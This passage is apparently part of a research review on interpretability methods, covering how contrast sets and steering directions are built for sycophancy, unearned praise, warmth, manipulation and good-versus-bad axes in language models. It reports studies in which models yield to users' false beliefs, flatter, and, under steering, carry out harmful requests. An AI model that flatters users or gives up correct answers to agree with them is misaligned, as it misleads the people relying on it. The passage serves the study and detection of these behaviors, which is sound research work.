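Vennemeyer and colleagues built a set much like this one, with praise in place of warmth. They used arithmetic problems and eight collections of simple facts, and varied whether the user's claim was correct and whether the reply praised the user. For sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise, they then computed the difference of means between the texts with that behavior and all the texts without it.

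Some replies contained remarks that resemble praise in form but don't flatter, such as calling the question "passable" or the user "not exceptional". The users introduced themselves as professors, so calling them brilliant for knowing what 18 − 12 is would be insincere. The researchers read the activations at the end of the reply. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, reading them two tokens earlier lowered the AUROC on arithmetic from 0.97 to 0.68.

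In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine of about 0.99. They began to separate around layer 10, and the cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat after layer 30. The AUROC for telling the behaviors apart rose from 0.6–0.8 in the early layers to above 0.97 in the middle layers. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both kinds of agreement throughout, with cosines below 0.2. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

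These results don't require the model to have a special representation of sycophancy. Let A be the effect on the activations of agreeing with the user, F the effect of giving a false answer and M the effect of the user being mistaken. If the effects add up and the four cells are equally common, the two differences of means are

sycophantic agreement − all other texts = 4/3 (A + F + M)

genuine agreement − all other texts = 4/3 (A − F − M)

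If the three effects are also at right angles, the cosine between the directions is (a² − f² − m²) / (a² + f² + m²), where a, f and m are their lengths. It is close to 1 when the agreement effect, a, is much larger than the other two, and 0 when a² equals f² + m². The drop from 0.99 to 0.07 could therefore occur simply because the middle layers represent whether the claims are true, as well as whether the answer matches the user's guess. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception.

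Adding known falsehoods that aren't deferential would be one way to test what the direction tracks. For instance, a user writing a quiz might ask for a wrong answer and suggest $15, and the model might reply "It's $15." If these texts scored as high as the yielding ones, the direction would be tracking false agreement of any kind.

This set could show little about whether steering was selective, because before steering Qwen3-30B agreed with every correct claim and almost no false ones. A crude push toward all agreement would raise sycophantic agreement and leave genuine agreement at its maximum, while a crude push the other way would lower genuine agreement and leave sycophantic agreement near its minimum. Steering along the sycophantic direction did look very selective, changing the rate of sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, and the next most affected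 behavior by only 1.0.

A harder test avoids most of this problem. It uses questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what lies under the Denver airport, and the model agreed with many false claims even before the researchers added a direction. The table shows how often the same model agreed with false and true claims after they added each direction.

| Direction added | Agrees with a false claim | Agrees with a true claim |
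|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 6.2% |
| Sycophantic agreement | 52.7% | 6.3% |
| Genuine agreement | 50.7% | 9.1% |
| Praise | 50.0% | 6.2% |

Each agreement direction mostly changed its own kind of agreement, which a nonspecific push wouldn't do. But the changes were only about three points, and the researchers didn't check here whether the model knew the answers. In conversations where a user keeps pressing a false belief, the sycophantic direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine agreement direction. The number of times the model changed sides rose by similar amounts, 0.14 with the sycophantic direction and 0.10 with the genuine one.

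### A direction that lowers all agreement

Questions of opinion have no right answer, so agreeing with a user about one isn't necessarily sycophantic. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) therefore tested Llama-3-8B on both sides of 25 topics in separate conversations. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, but it rejected the reverse about as often, so it had a stable preference. On seven topics, including cats versus dogs and tea versus coffee, it agreed with the user 93% of the time on average, whichever side the user took.

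Buchan subtracted the average activation for agreement from the average for disagreement and added the result to the model's activations while it answered. Sycophantic agreement fell by 89%. Agreement with correct facts, such as the Earth being round, started at a similar level and fell by 14%. A test that included only false claims and matters of taste would not have shown this side effect.

Activations for the two kinds of agreement varied along different sets of directions, or subspaces. The similarity between the subspaces was 0.15 to 0.20, where 1 means identical. Random splits of the same activations reached only about 0.32, so the difference is real but smaller than the scale suggests. The steering direction still projected almost equally onto both subspaces, with a ratio between 0.90 and 0.97.

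Buchan's result seems to conflict with the selective steering that Vennemeyer and colleagues found, but the two studies used different contrasts. Buchan contrasted agreement with disagreement, which yields mostly what sycophantic and genuine agreement share. Vennemeyer and colleagues contrasted each kind of agreement with a group that included the other kind. To get a direction for yielding, a designer therefore has to include genuine agreement among the texts without the trait. The studies also differed in layer. Buchan steered at layer 8, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the two kinds of agreement still overlapped in early layers.

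If the direction projects equally onto both kinds of agreement, it is puzzling that steering changed the model's agreement with facts so much less. Buchan suspects that the difference arises as the model generates its answer, or in components that the analysis didn't separate. The model may also have been more certain of the facts than the trials could show. It can answer "yes" in all twenty trials whether the probability of "yes" is 97% or 99.99%, but overturning the higher probability takes much stronger steering. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" would test this.

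Buchan's prompt told the model to answer like a friend in a casual conversation. Agreement on the sycophantic topics was 93% with this prompt, 5% with a neutral prompt, and 2% with a prompt asking for an expert's honest assessment. Friendly prompts are therefore an easy way to collect replies that give in to the user. But if the replies that correct the user come from expert prompts, the direction will also reflect the difference between answering as a friend and answering as an expert. Both groups should include replies to both kinds of prompt.

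A drop in agreement is also weak evidence of which direction caused it. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered two models with existing vectors for roles such as skeptic and judge, which Lu and colleagues had extracted without any data on sycophancy. In Gemma 2 27B, three of these vectors achieved on average 68% of the effect of a vector built to target sycophancy, and in Qwen 3 32B they achieved 98%. Their cosines with that vector were below 0.17 in magnitude. Random vectors also reduced sycophancy somewhat in Qwen. The researchers also checked 16 factual claims, half of them false, and Qwen still got all of them right under the skeptic and judge vectors. This is a simple test for indiscriminate disagreement, but 16 claims are too few to rule out a small effect.

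### Praise that nobody earned

Unlike agreement, praise has no correct answer to compare it with. "Great job!" suits a five-year-old who has solved a simple sum and sounds odd to an engineer who has solved the same one. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, therefore measure excess praise as the praise a reply contains, P, minus the praise the situation warrants, W:

excess = max(0, P − W), where W = α σ(β₀ + β(q − e))

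Here q is the quality of the user's contribution, e is the quality expected from that user, and σ is an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends. Warranted praise therefore rises, up to a limit, when people do better than expected. The researchers calculated it separately for praise of the person, the effort and the result, and fitted the constants to their own judgments of whether the praise in a reply was excessive.

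On held-out replies, the measure had an AUROC of 0.919 against those judgments, compared with 0.851 for the amount of praise alone and 0.700 for a language model that judged the whole conversation. Two experienced schoolteachers who had not seen the method also labeled replies. The measure's AUROC against their labels was 0.843, and the language model's was 0.699. So a designer who uses a judge model to label replies as "sycophantic" may get poor labels even if the model's input includes the whole conversation.

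The word "excessive" still involves a value judgment, but the measure expresses that judgment as constants that others can inspect and change. The teachers agreed with each other at 0.58 and with the researchers at 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The example of the child and the engineer is more useful for a contrast set than the formula because it keeps the praise word for word and changes only who receives it. The direction therefore can't come from warm vocabulary. A full two-by-two set would add a plain "That's correct" for each of them. Collecting natural examples is riskier because excess praise varies widely by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced it in 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning and 1.3% of replies about economics, so a direction built from such replies could partly reflect the difference between those subjects.

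### How warmth affects users and models

People may overlook sycophancy when it comes in a neutral tone. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of a chatbot. Each version either adopted the user's opinion or kept presenting both sides, and used either a complimentary or a neutral tone. Participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed from 1 to 7.

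| | Complimentary | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts the user's opinion | 3.55 | 4.09 |
| Keeps presenting both sides | 4.03 | 3.71 |

Adopting the user's opinion made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral one seem more authentic. If the raters of a contrast set react the same way, they will miss sycophancy more often when its tone is neutral than when it is warm. Filtering the set by their ratings would then bring warmth back into the direction. Showing raters the model's answer to the question without the user's opinion, beside its reply to the user, should help them see whether it changed its answer to agree.

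The evidence for this pattern is modest. The interaction explained about 2% of the variation (p = 0.033), and participants barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary chatbot 4.97 for warmth and praise and the neutral one 4.81. Sun and Wang report that difference as significant, but it is small relative to the standard error of 0.11 on each average. The neutral chatbot was also more formal.

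Warmth and yielding to the user also seem to be linked in the models themselves. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models on replies from real conversations, rewritten in a warmer style that was meant to keep the content. The models' error rates on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief.

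As a control, the researchers trained three of the models on the same replies rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. Training on rewritten replies therefore doesn't explain the mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues caution that the warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth.

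This result favors the model as the source of badness in trait directions, over the stimuli or the trait's meaning. The warm replies were meant to be just as accurate, yet learning to write like them made the models yield more. A model asked to write a warm correction may therefore soften it until it no longer corrects anything, so someone has to check that every warm correction still contains the right answer.

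### What counts as manipulation

For manipulation, the main difficulty is the definition. There are three common ones:

- **Hidden influence.** The manipulator conceals something about the influence. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) calls this perhaps the most influential idea.
- **Bypassing reason.** The manipulator gets around the person's deliberation. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes assistants that subvert a user's rational capabilities in a way that isn't transparent.
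- **Exploiting weakness.** The manipulator takes advantage of a flaw in how people judge things, such as a bias or a strong emotion. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation in this way, and adds that it often works covertly.

The definitions often agree, but everyday cases can separate them. The verdicts in this table are open to argument, especially in the last row.

| Case | Hidden? | Bypasses reason? | Exploits a weakness? |
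|---|---|---|---|
| A mother says "After all I've done for you" to make her son visit | No | Yes | Yes, guilt |
| A chatbot gives sound reasons to buy a kettle but hides its commission | Yes | No | No |
| A shop plays slow music so that customers stay longer | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| A cigarette packet shows a diseased lung | No | Partly | Yes, fear |

*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* argues that defining manipulation as hidden influence is both too broad and too narrow. The kettle is a plausible example of the first problem, and the guilt trip of the second. The paper also points out that the definition must specify what is hidden. If not disclosing AI authorship were enough, every unlabeled AI text that influences someone would be manipulative.

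*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) finds no consensus on how to define manipulation and sorts the possible definitions by how they treat incentives, intent, covertness and harm. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) includes intent in its definition so that accidental influence doesn't count. It cites an account in which a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective.

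The working definition of manipulation for contrast sets is influencing someone's choice by means that one hides from them, which places it in the first group. A writer can state outright in the text what the speaker hides, whereas judging whether someone's reason was bypassed requires a theory of reasoning. The definition leaves out open guilt trips, which are best kept as a separate test of whether the finished direction extends to such tactics.

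### Courteous and rude, honest and not

Suppose a rental agent wants Priya to take an apartment. In one version of the text, two strangers phoned him that morning to ask about it. In the other, he had two colleagues phone and ask so that he could mention the calls to Priya.

| | Courteous | Rude |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation (colleagues phoned) | "Please don't feel rushed, but two other people asked about it this morning." | "Stop dithering. Two other people asked about it this morning." |
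| Honest persuasion (strangers phoned) | "Please don't feel rushed, but two other people asked about it this morning." | "Stop dithering. Two other people asked about it this morning." |

The agent says the same words in both rows, so only the background distinguishes manipulation from honest persuasion. His statement is always true, which keeps outright lies out of the set. It still misleads Priya when the callers are colleagues, so a direction built only from such cases might track deception.

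Other scenarios should therefore involve hidden influence without a false belief. For example, a salesman might phone a customer at eleven at night because he has noticed that she gives in when she is tired. In the honest version, he phones at eleven because she asked him to call after her shift. He can make the same accurate pitch in both versions, and he can be polite or rude in either.

Some tactics, such as polite flattery and rude mockery, are hard to deliver in the opposite tone. If the polite manipulators all flatter and the rude ones all mock, tone and tactic vary together. Urgency, guilt and good timing work in either tone, so they are the best tactics for the main set.

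### Whether manipulation can be benign

The square varies only courtesy, so manipulation may still be morally worse than honest persuasion and have worse effects. A designer therefore also needs cases in which manipulation does some good. Some definitions make these hard to find. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* ties manipulation by an assistant to outcomes that favor the AI, its designers or a third party, which excludes most influence for the person's own benefit. A definition that requires harm excludes all harmless cases.

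*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) first determines whether something is manipulation, then assesses how serious it is, given the person's vulnerability, the balance of power and whether the person can undo the result. On this account, the same tactic can be acceptable with one person and wrong with another.

A police negotiator might ask a man on a bridge about his dog to keep him talking until rescuers can reach him. The negotiator hides the purpose of the question, so this fits the working definition of manipulation. Many people would hesitate to call it that, but if the concept is thick, their hesitation may only show that they approve of what the negotiator did. Raters should therefore judge whether the negotiator hides how they are influencing the man, without seeing the word "manipulation".

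If raters still reject most of the benign cases, the researcher can use a weaker design that leaves out good texts and compares harmful manipulation with harmful but open influence, such as a robber's threat or sincere but terrible financial advice. As with any set of only bad texts, the result shows what the trait looks like when it does harm. That may be enough for a company that wants to detect only the objectionable cases.

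### Polite rewrites that lose the message

One way to produce courteous and rude versions of a text is to have a model rewrite it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* with messages from Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. They rewrote 13 messages in four styles from a standard theory of politeness. Three of the direct rewrites failed an automatic check of their meaning, which left 49 rewrites. Two researchers then judged each one without knowing which style the model had aimed for. The table shows how often both recognized the style and how often both thought the meaning had been preserved.

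| Style | Style recognized | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 100% | 70% |
| Friendly, affirming the listener | 92% | 85% |
| Deferential, minimizing the imposition | 77% | 92% |
| Hinting | 69% | 8% |

Messages rewritten as hints nearly always lost their original meaning. In one case, the original accused a player of looking like a wolf protecting a partner, but the rewrite left everyone else to decide what the pattern meant. The automatic checks had let such rewrites through, so a designer can't rely on those checks alone. When the researchers judged rewrites themselves, they agreed well on style (0.77, where 0 is chance) but hardly at all on meaning (0.14), because one of them flagged far more losses of meaning than the other. A more concrete question, such as "Whom does the speaker accuse, and why?", might produce better agreement.

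Each polite style also has its own risk in a manipulation set. A hint conceals what the speaker wants, so it can add hidden influence to an honest text. Deferential wording often includes hedges, which make the speaker sound less certain. The friendly version of one message added "let's stick together on this one", an appeal to loyalty that could itself be a manipulative tactic. Adding a courteous or rude opening to a fixed sentence, as in the apartment example, avoids most of these risks.

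Li and colleagues then replayed days from 30 games, rewriting one player's messages to be direct or friendly and using one language model for all the other players. Neither style reliably changed how much the other players trusted the speaker or how they voted. Courtesy can therefore be obvious to human readers yet have little effect on a model's decisions. Li and colleagues didn't examine activations, so their results don't show whether the model represented the difference.

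### Exploitation without deception

Steering offers some evidence on whether manipulation is distinct from badness in general. Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, studied the Dark Triad of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. They had Llama-3.3-70B respond to 140 questionnaire statements, first as a manipulator who exploits and deceives without remorse, then as a kind and honest person. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into more interpretable features, to find the features that differed most between the two sets of answers. The top three were labeled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences".

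The two prompts form a natural set, so the features could easily track badness alone. If they do, strengthening them should make every kind of bad behavior more likely. The table shows the model's answers to some short scenarios before and after steering, on a scale where 5 is the worst.

| Scenario | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a colleague's error for personal advantage | 2.0 | 4.0 |
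| Letting a useful misunderstanding persist | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Retaliating for a public insult | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Letting a colleague take the blame | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Hiding a car's defect from a buyer | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Berg and Lulla classify the last two scenarios as deception and conclude that exploitation and deception may have separate mechanisms. The deception scores could change. When a prompt told the model to be Machiavellian, it averaged 4.83 across all twelve scenarios, so no single score was below 3. The features therefore don't control bad behavior in general.

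The evidence that deception is separate from exploitation is weaker. It rests on two scenarios, and both scores were already at the minimum, where a small shift in the model's inclinations might not change its answer. The classification is also debatable, because letting a misunderstanding persist counts as exploitation here but leaves someone with a false belief, just as hiding the car's defect does.

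A separate game in which the model could lie for money showed no change either. But the Machiavellian prompt didn't change the model's choices in that game, and the model seemed to recommend the second option by default, so the game probably couldn't have detected a difference.

A manipulation set is more useful if it records, for each item, both whether the speaker hides the means of influence and whether the item creates or preserves a false belief. The staged phone calls about the apartment create a false belief, but the late-night sales call doesn't.

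## Building the good-versus-bad axis

To measure how much badness remains in a trait direction, a researcher needs to compare it with a second direction that separates good from bad in the same model. The researcher can also compute this good-versus-bad axis as a difference of means, but from different texts than those used for the trait direction.

The trait items already have labels for good and bad, but building the axis from them can inflate its cosine with the trait direction. In a natural set, the labels for lying and badness coincide, so the axis and the lie direction are the same vector, and their cosine is 1 whatever the model represents. Crossing the set helps, but any remaining imbalance affects both directions. If the two labels have a correlation of φ, the trait direction is proportional to T + φV and the axis to V + φT. In the earlier example, where V is twice as long as T and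 at right angles to it, a 60/40 split gives a cosine of 0.46, compared with 0.37 for an axis from separate texts. An axis from even a perfectly balanced set is based on the kinds of harm in that set's scenarios, such as hurt feelings before a party, and may miss other kinds of badness.

### Why one axis is not enough

An axis that mixes the four kinds of valence (moral worth, tone, outcome and assistant approval) can hide valence in a trait direction, because positive valence of one kind can cancel negative valence of another. Flattery, for instance, is warm in tone, but developers disapprove of it. Suppose a sycophancy direction has a cosine of 0.4 with a tone axis and −0.4 with an approval axis, and the two axes are at right angles. The direction would have a cosine of 0 with an axis halfway between them, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that it contained no valence.

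Separate axes are most useful if the model represents these kinds of goodness separately. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models do this for moral, grammatical and economic value. They started with 17 sentences about actions (seven moral, seven immoral and three neutral) and wrote four versions of each, with progressively more grammatical errors. "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" became "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes". For a second set, they kept the grammar correct and added an irrelevant object at four price levels, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist that ranged from a $25 Casio to a Patek Philippe. Each set has 68 sentences, and morality varies independently of grammar in the first set and of price in the second.

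People judged morality and grammar almost independently. One group of 67 English speakers rated the first set for morality and another rated it for grammar, and their average ratings had a correlation of 0.05. When models rated the same sentences, the correlation was 0.46 for Qwen 2.5-7B and 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B. On a scale from −10 to 10 for grammar, Qwen gave −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, but 9.29 to an ungrammatical sentence about spending "my retirement saving" on clean water for poor villages.

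The table shows how strongly six models' ratings of grammar and price correlated with the quantity they were supposed to measure, and with morality.

| Model | Grammar rating and grammar | Grammar rating and morality | Price rating and price | Price rating and morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
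| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.92 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

Moral value distorted the ratings of grammar and price, but all six models' moral ratings were almost unrelated to grammar or price and correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. Stronger models mostly kept the kinds of value separate, although parameter count did not predict which models would. Researchers who study trait directions often use the small open models that did worst at this, including Qwen 2.5-7B.

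Immoral acts and bad grammar might both lower a rating simply because both are unusual in training text. Cho and colleagues checked this with versions of the sentences to which Qwen assigned equal probability at every level of grammar. The correlation between Qwen's moral and grammatical ratings was still 0.40.

### Morality inside the other axes

To see whether the same mixing occurs in the activations, Cho and colleagues built an axis for each value. For morality, they subtracted the average activation for 48 sentences about bad actions from the average for 48 about good ones, reading each at its last token. To validate the axis, they scored 464 other scenarios that people had rated for earlier studies, and the scores correlated with the ratings. Scores on the price axis correlated with the real prices of new objects at 0.77 in Qwen 2.5-7B, 0.78 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.49 in Mistral Small 24B.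 As a control, the researchers scored animals, US states and types of weather on all three axes and found no significant correlation with people's ratings of size, temperature or wetness.

On the crossed sentences, the correlation between scores on Qwen's moral and grammatical axes was highest in layer 21, at 0.75. There, too, a sentence's morality affected its scores on both axes, while its grammar affected only its score on the grammatical axis.

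This happened even though the grammar axis came from sentences with no moral content, such as "I go to the store" and "I goes to the store". Choosing morally neutral texts therefore doesn't guarantee an axis free of morality. A tone or outcome axis could pick up morality in the same way, so a researcher has to test it on texts in which morality varies independently of tone or outcome.

Base models showed the same overlap between different kinds of goodness, so assistant training can't be the only cause, though it might increase the overlap.

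Cho and colleagues then intervened on the moral axis while the model rated the sentences. With d for the axis (at length 1) and x for an activation, they replaced x with

x − 2(d · x)d

Subtracting (d · x)d once removes the moral component, but this hadn't given reliable results, so the researchers subtracted it twice, which reverses the component. In Qwen's middle layers, the reversal lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. The model's grammar ratings moved closer to people's, and the correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Ratings of animal size and the other controls didn't change consistently.

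The intervention shows that the moral direction affects the other judgments, but its effect is more complicated than removing a contaminant. If a grammar rating were just grammar plus a share of morality, reversing the moral share would make the ratings favor bad deeds over good ones, without making them more accurate. The improvement suggests that the reversed component partly canceled moral information represented in other directions or added in later layers. The improvement varied by layer, and the figure of 0.55 comes from the best one.

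### An axis that may only mean yes

Other research suggests a single axis might serve for every kind of evaluation. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, prompted Qwen 2.5-14B to evaluate 175 statements on 40 topics, such as whether abortion should be legal. The model output either A for support or B for oppose, or a rating from 0 to 9. They applied principal component analysis to the activations at the last token before the answer. In layer 28, one component accounted for 26.3% of the variation and had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's decision.

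Lu, Song and Wang extracted the leading component from two other tasks in the same way. One task was to judge whether a word is positive or negative, and the other was whether a statement such as "'a' comes before 'b'" is right or wrong. Scores on the opinion component correlated at 0.964 with scores on the word component and at 0.995 with scores on the letter component. They conclude that the model represents "good" and "true" on a shared dimension, which they call the valence-assent axis.

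These correlations make the axes look more alike than they are. In each task the activations tend to form two clusters, one for each answer, and any two axes that put the clusters in the same order will give highly correlated scores. The axes themselves correlate at only 0.56 and 0.64, which is far above chance but low enough that much of each axis could be specific to its task.

All three tasks also ask for a verdict. The model prepares its answer at the last token, so the component the tasks share could simply distinguish "yes" from "no", rather than good from bad or true from false. Results for Gemma 2 9B support this interpretation, because the component followed the answer that the model was about to give. The model got 51% of the letter questions right, no better than guessing, yet its opinion and letter components still gave scores that correlated at 0.95. The scores separated the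 model's "right" answers from its "wrong" ones perfectly (an AUROC of 1.000), but separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of only 0.706.

One control gives some evidence against the yes/no interpretation but doesn't rule it out. The researchers steered the model along the axis while it chose between two words, without asking it to judge anything. Steering strongly affected the choice in pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect" but had no significant effect on neutral pairs such as "apple" and "banana", so it didn't just favor one option regardless of meaning. But a yes/no axis could produce the same result, because "correct" expresses agreement as well as something good, while the fruit names express neither.

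A better test would use questions to which "yes" is bad news. If a model is asked whether a patient's tumor has spread, steering it toward good should make it lean toward "no", while steering it toward assent should make it lean toward "yes". Until someone runs such a test, building the axis from texts that the model only reads is safer.

### Axes from a model's choices

A model's choices can also show what it favors. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose between two tasks, drawn from a set of 6,000 that included math problems, ordinary requests and harmful ones. They used the choices to compute a utility for each task, which is higher the more the model prefers it. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utility from the activation at the end of the user's message, and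 called the probe's direction the preference vector.

The probe's predicted utilities for new tasks correlated with the actual utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic out of the training data and tested the probe on it, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. Probes trained on the output of a separate text-embedding model did worse, so the content of the tasks doesn't seem to explain all of the accuracy. The vector also scored true statements higher than false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen, although the researchers hadn't trained it to tell them apart. This is some evidence that it works as a general valence axis.

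In Gemma, the researchers added the vector to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Swapping the two tasks changed Gemma's chance of choosing a given task from about 1% to about 99%. The same method had no comparable effect in Qwen.

The preference vector's meaning depends on the character the model is playing, which complicates its use as the approval axis. It otherwise seems a natural choice, since developers train assistants to accept some tasks and refuse others. In Gemma with no special instructions, answers that carried out harmful requests scored 4.5 points lower than answers to matching harmless ones. With a prompt that made the model play an evil character, they scored 1.2 points higher. In Qwen, the gap shrank but didn't reverse. The persona-vector recipe collects examples of bad traits with system prompts that request them. If those prompts are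 still there when a researcher reads the activations, they may change what the axis measures, so the trait items and the axis texts should all have the same neutral prompt or none.

The steering results are another reason for caution. When Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma toward the preferred end of the vector, the share of harmful requests it carried out rose from 0% to 65%. Steering toward the good end of an axis for what developers approve of should make the model less likely to carry out such requests. The vector may be closer to a measure of how attractive the current task is to the model.

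Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, went the other way and tested whether an axis for feelings affects choices. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 56 short first-person passages for each of four pleasant states (contentment, flow, relief and serenity) and four unpleasant ones (distress, frustration, weariness and dread), plus 96 neutral passages. For each model under study, they averaged the activations over all the tokens of a passage at the middle layer. The axis is

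v = (I − UᵀU)(h₊ − h₋)

where h₊ and h₋ are the averages for pleasant and unpleasant passages, I is the identity matrix, and the rows of U are the ten directions along which the neutral passages vary most. The first factor removes those ten directions, which reflect differences found in any text.

A model then described two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", six times each without steering. The researchers had it process the finished transcript again and added the axis only during the turns about one zone. They then turned steering off and asked the model which zone it would like to continue in. The words were identical in every condition, so the steering could affect the choice only through the stored results of the model's earlier computation.

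OLMo 2 32B's preference for a zone rose steadily as the steering became more positive. Berg and Kaiser found robust effects in five of seven models, but not in Qwen 3 32B or Gemma 3 27B. When they asked which zone to avoid, the effect reversed in every model that had shown one. The axis therefore does more than make a model name a particular zone. The valence-assent axis lacks this kind of check.

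Random directions had much smaller effects on the choice. So did directions for indoor/outdoor, large/small and fast/slow in the five models with a clear effect. These three directions are better controls than random ones because they also have a meaning that the model could respond to.

Berg and Kaiser also compared OLMo at different stages of training. The axis pointed in almost the same direction at every stage, but it had little effect on the base model's choices. Most of the effect appeared when the developers trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

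### Comparing emotion axes

A tone axis is easy to build from stories about emotions, and quite different collections of stories give usable results. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes an axis that Anthropic researchers built in Claude Sonnet 4.5 from stories about 171 emotions. The leading component of the resulting vectors correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is.

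Far fewer stories can be enough to build the axis. Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, wrote nine, one per emotion, and had a model paraphrase each one 50 times. They averaged the activations for each story and took the leading component of the nine averages. In Qwen3-4B, this axis separated positive from negative movie reviews with an AUROC of 0.832, almost as well as a classifier trained on 5,000 labeled reviews (0.837). Agreement was 0.995 among the axes from six sizes of Qwen 3, but averaged 0.585 between model families. The method failed in three older, small models. The axis therefore needs to be validated again in each model.

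Emotions vary in arousal (how calm or excited they are) as well as valence (how pleasant they are). Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, measured how easily a classifier could distinguish emotions using a model's activations for Reddit comments, and used the results to map the emotions. They compared the map with human ratings of valence and arousal for 17 emotions. The map matched the ratings better than chance in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B and 17 of 32 layers of Mistral 7B. The emotions form a V on the map with neutral at the point, so strong feelings, whether pleasant or unpleasant, differ from neutral in arousal as well as valence.

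An axis from neutral to unpleasant texts would therefore partly track excitement. Comparing pleasant with unpleasant texts avoids this problem only if both sets are equally calm or excited. Three of Berg and Kaiser's four pleasant states are calm, while distress and dread are agitated, so their axis may partly reflect calmness. Adding joyful excitement and quiet gloom would balance the sets better.

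It can also be unclear whose feelings an emotion axis tracks. According to Williams, the Anthropic researchers found that the model used the same representations for the emotions of the assistant, the user and fictional characters. Berg and Kaiser likewise found that steering passages about a visitor called Maya affected the model's own choice about as much as steering passages about its own visits. Someone telling a white lie may be uneasy while the listener is delighted. A score on the tone axis doesn't show whose feelings it reflects, so the validation texts should include cases where two people feel differently.

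Williams argues that current experiments don't separate valence in a model from preferences, value judgments, feelings attributed to others, or role-play. This is a reason to build several axes for a contrast set and not to assume that any one of them measures valence itself.

### A recipe for four axes

The table gives a starting point for each axis, combining the methods above with new examples. The outcome and approval rows are the least tested.

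| Axis | Contrast between texts | What to hold constant | Question for the raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral worth | A nurse sits up with a dying patient, or steals his painkillers | Flat wording, setting, how things turn out | How right or wrong was the act? |
| Emotional tone | A traveler writes home in high spirits, or in a gloomy mood | Events, level of excitement, no wrongdoing | How pleasant or unpleasant does the writer sound? |
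| Outcome | Rain saves a farmer's crop, or hail destroys it | Flat wording, nobody to praise or blame | How well did things turn out for the farmer? |
| Assistant approval | An assistant answers a harmless request, or needlessly refuses it | Request, politeness, no harm to anyone | Would you approve of this reply from an AI assistant? |

Right acts usually turn out well, so the moral and outcome sets also need reversed items, such as a man who runs into a burning house to save a child but fails, or one who poisons a drink that nobody touches. Accidents and good luck help with the outcome axis because nobody is responsible for them. A study that Berg and Kaiser cite extracted a similar axis from rewarded and punished attempts at a neutral task, but that axis concerns success at the model's own task rather than the effect on a listener.

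None of the texts should contain the trait under study, which is easy to overlook in a ready-made moral set. The bad examples that Cho and colleagues print include someone who causes a tsunami and claims it was natural, and someone who fakes a video of a world leader declaring war. Both involve deception, so an axis built from them would overlap with a lie direction even if that direction contained no badness. Theft and cruelty are better choices for a study of lying, as long as nobody conceals them.

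The good and bad acts in the same examples differ in topic. The bad acts involve a nuclear device, nanobots and an engineered virus, and several of the good ones are rescues, so an axis could partly separate them by technology or scale. Its success on 464 unrelated scenarios suggests that it also tracks morality, but pairs that share a setting, such as the two about the nurse, control for topic more directly. Each axis should also draw on many topics. When Gilg and colleagues removed one of their five sources of tasks and refitted the preference vector, its cosine with the original ranged from 0.71 to 0.96, depending on the source removed.

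The studies also read their axes at different points in the text and the model.

| Source of the axis | Token | Layer |
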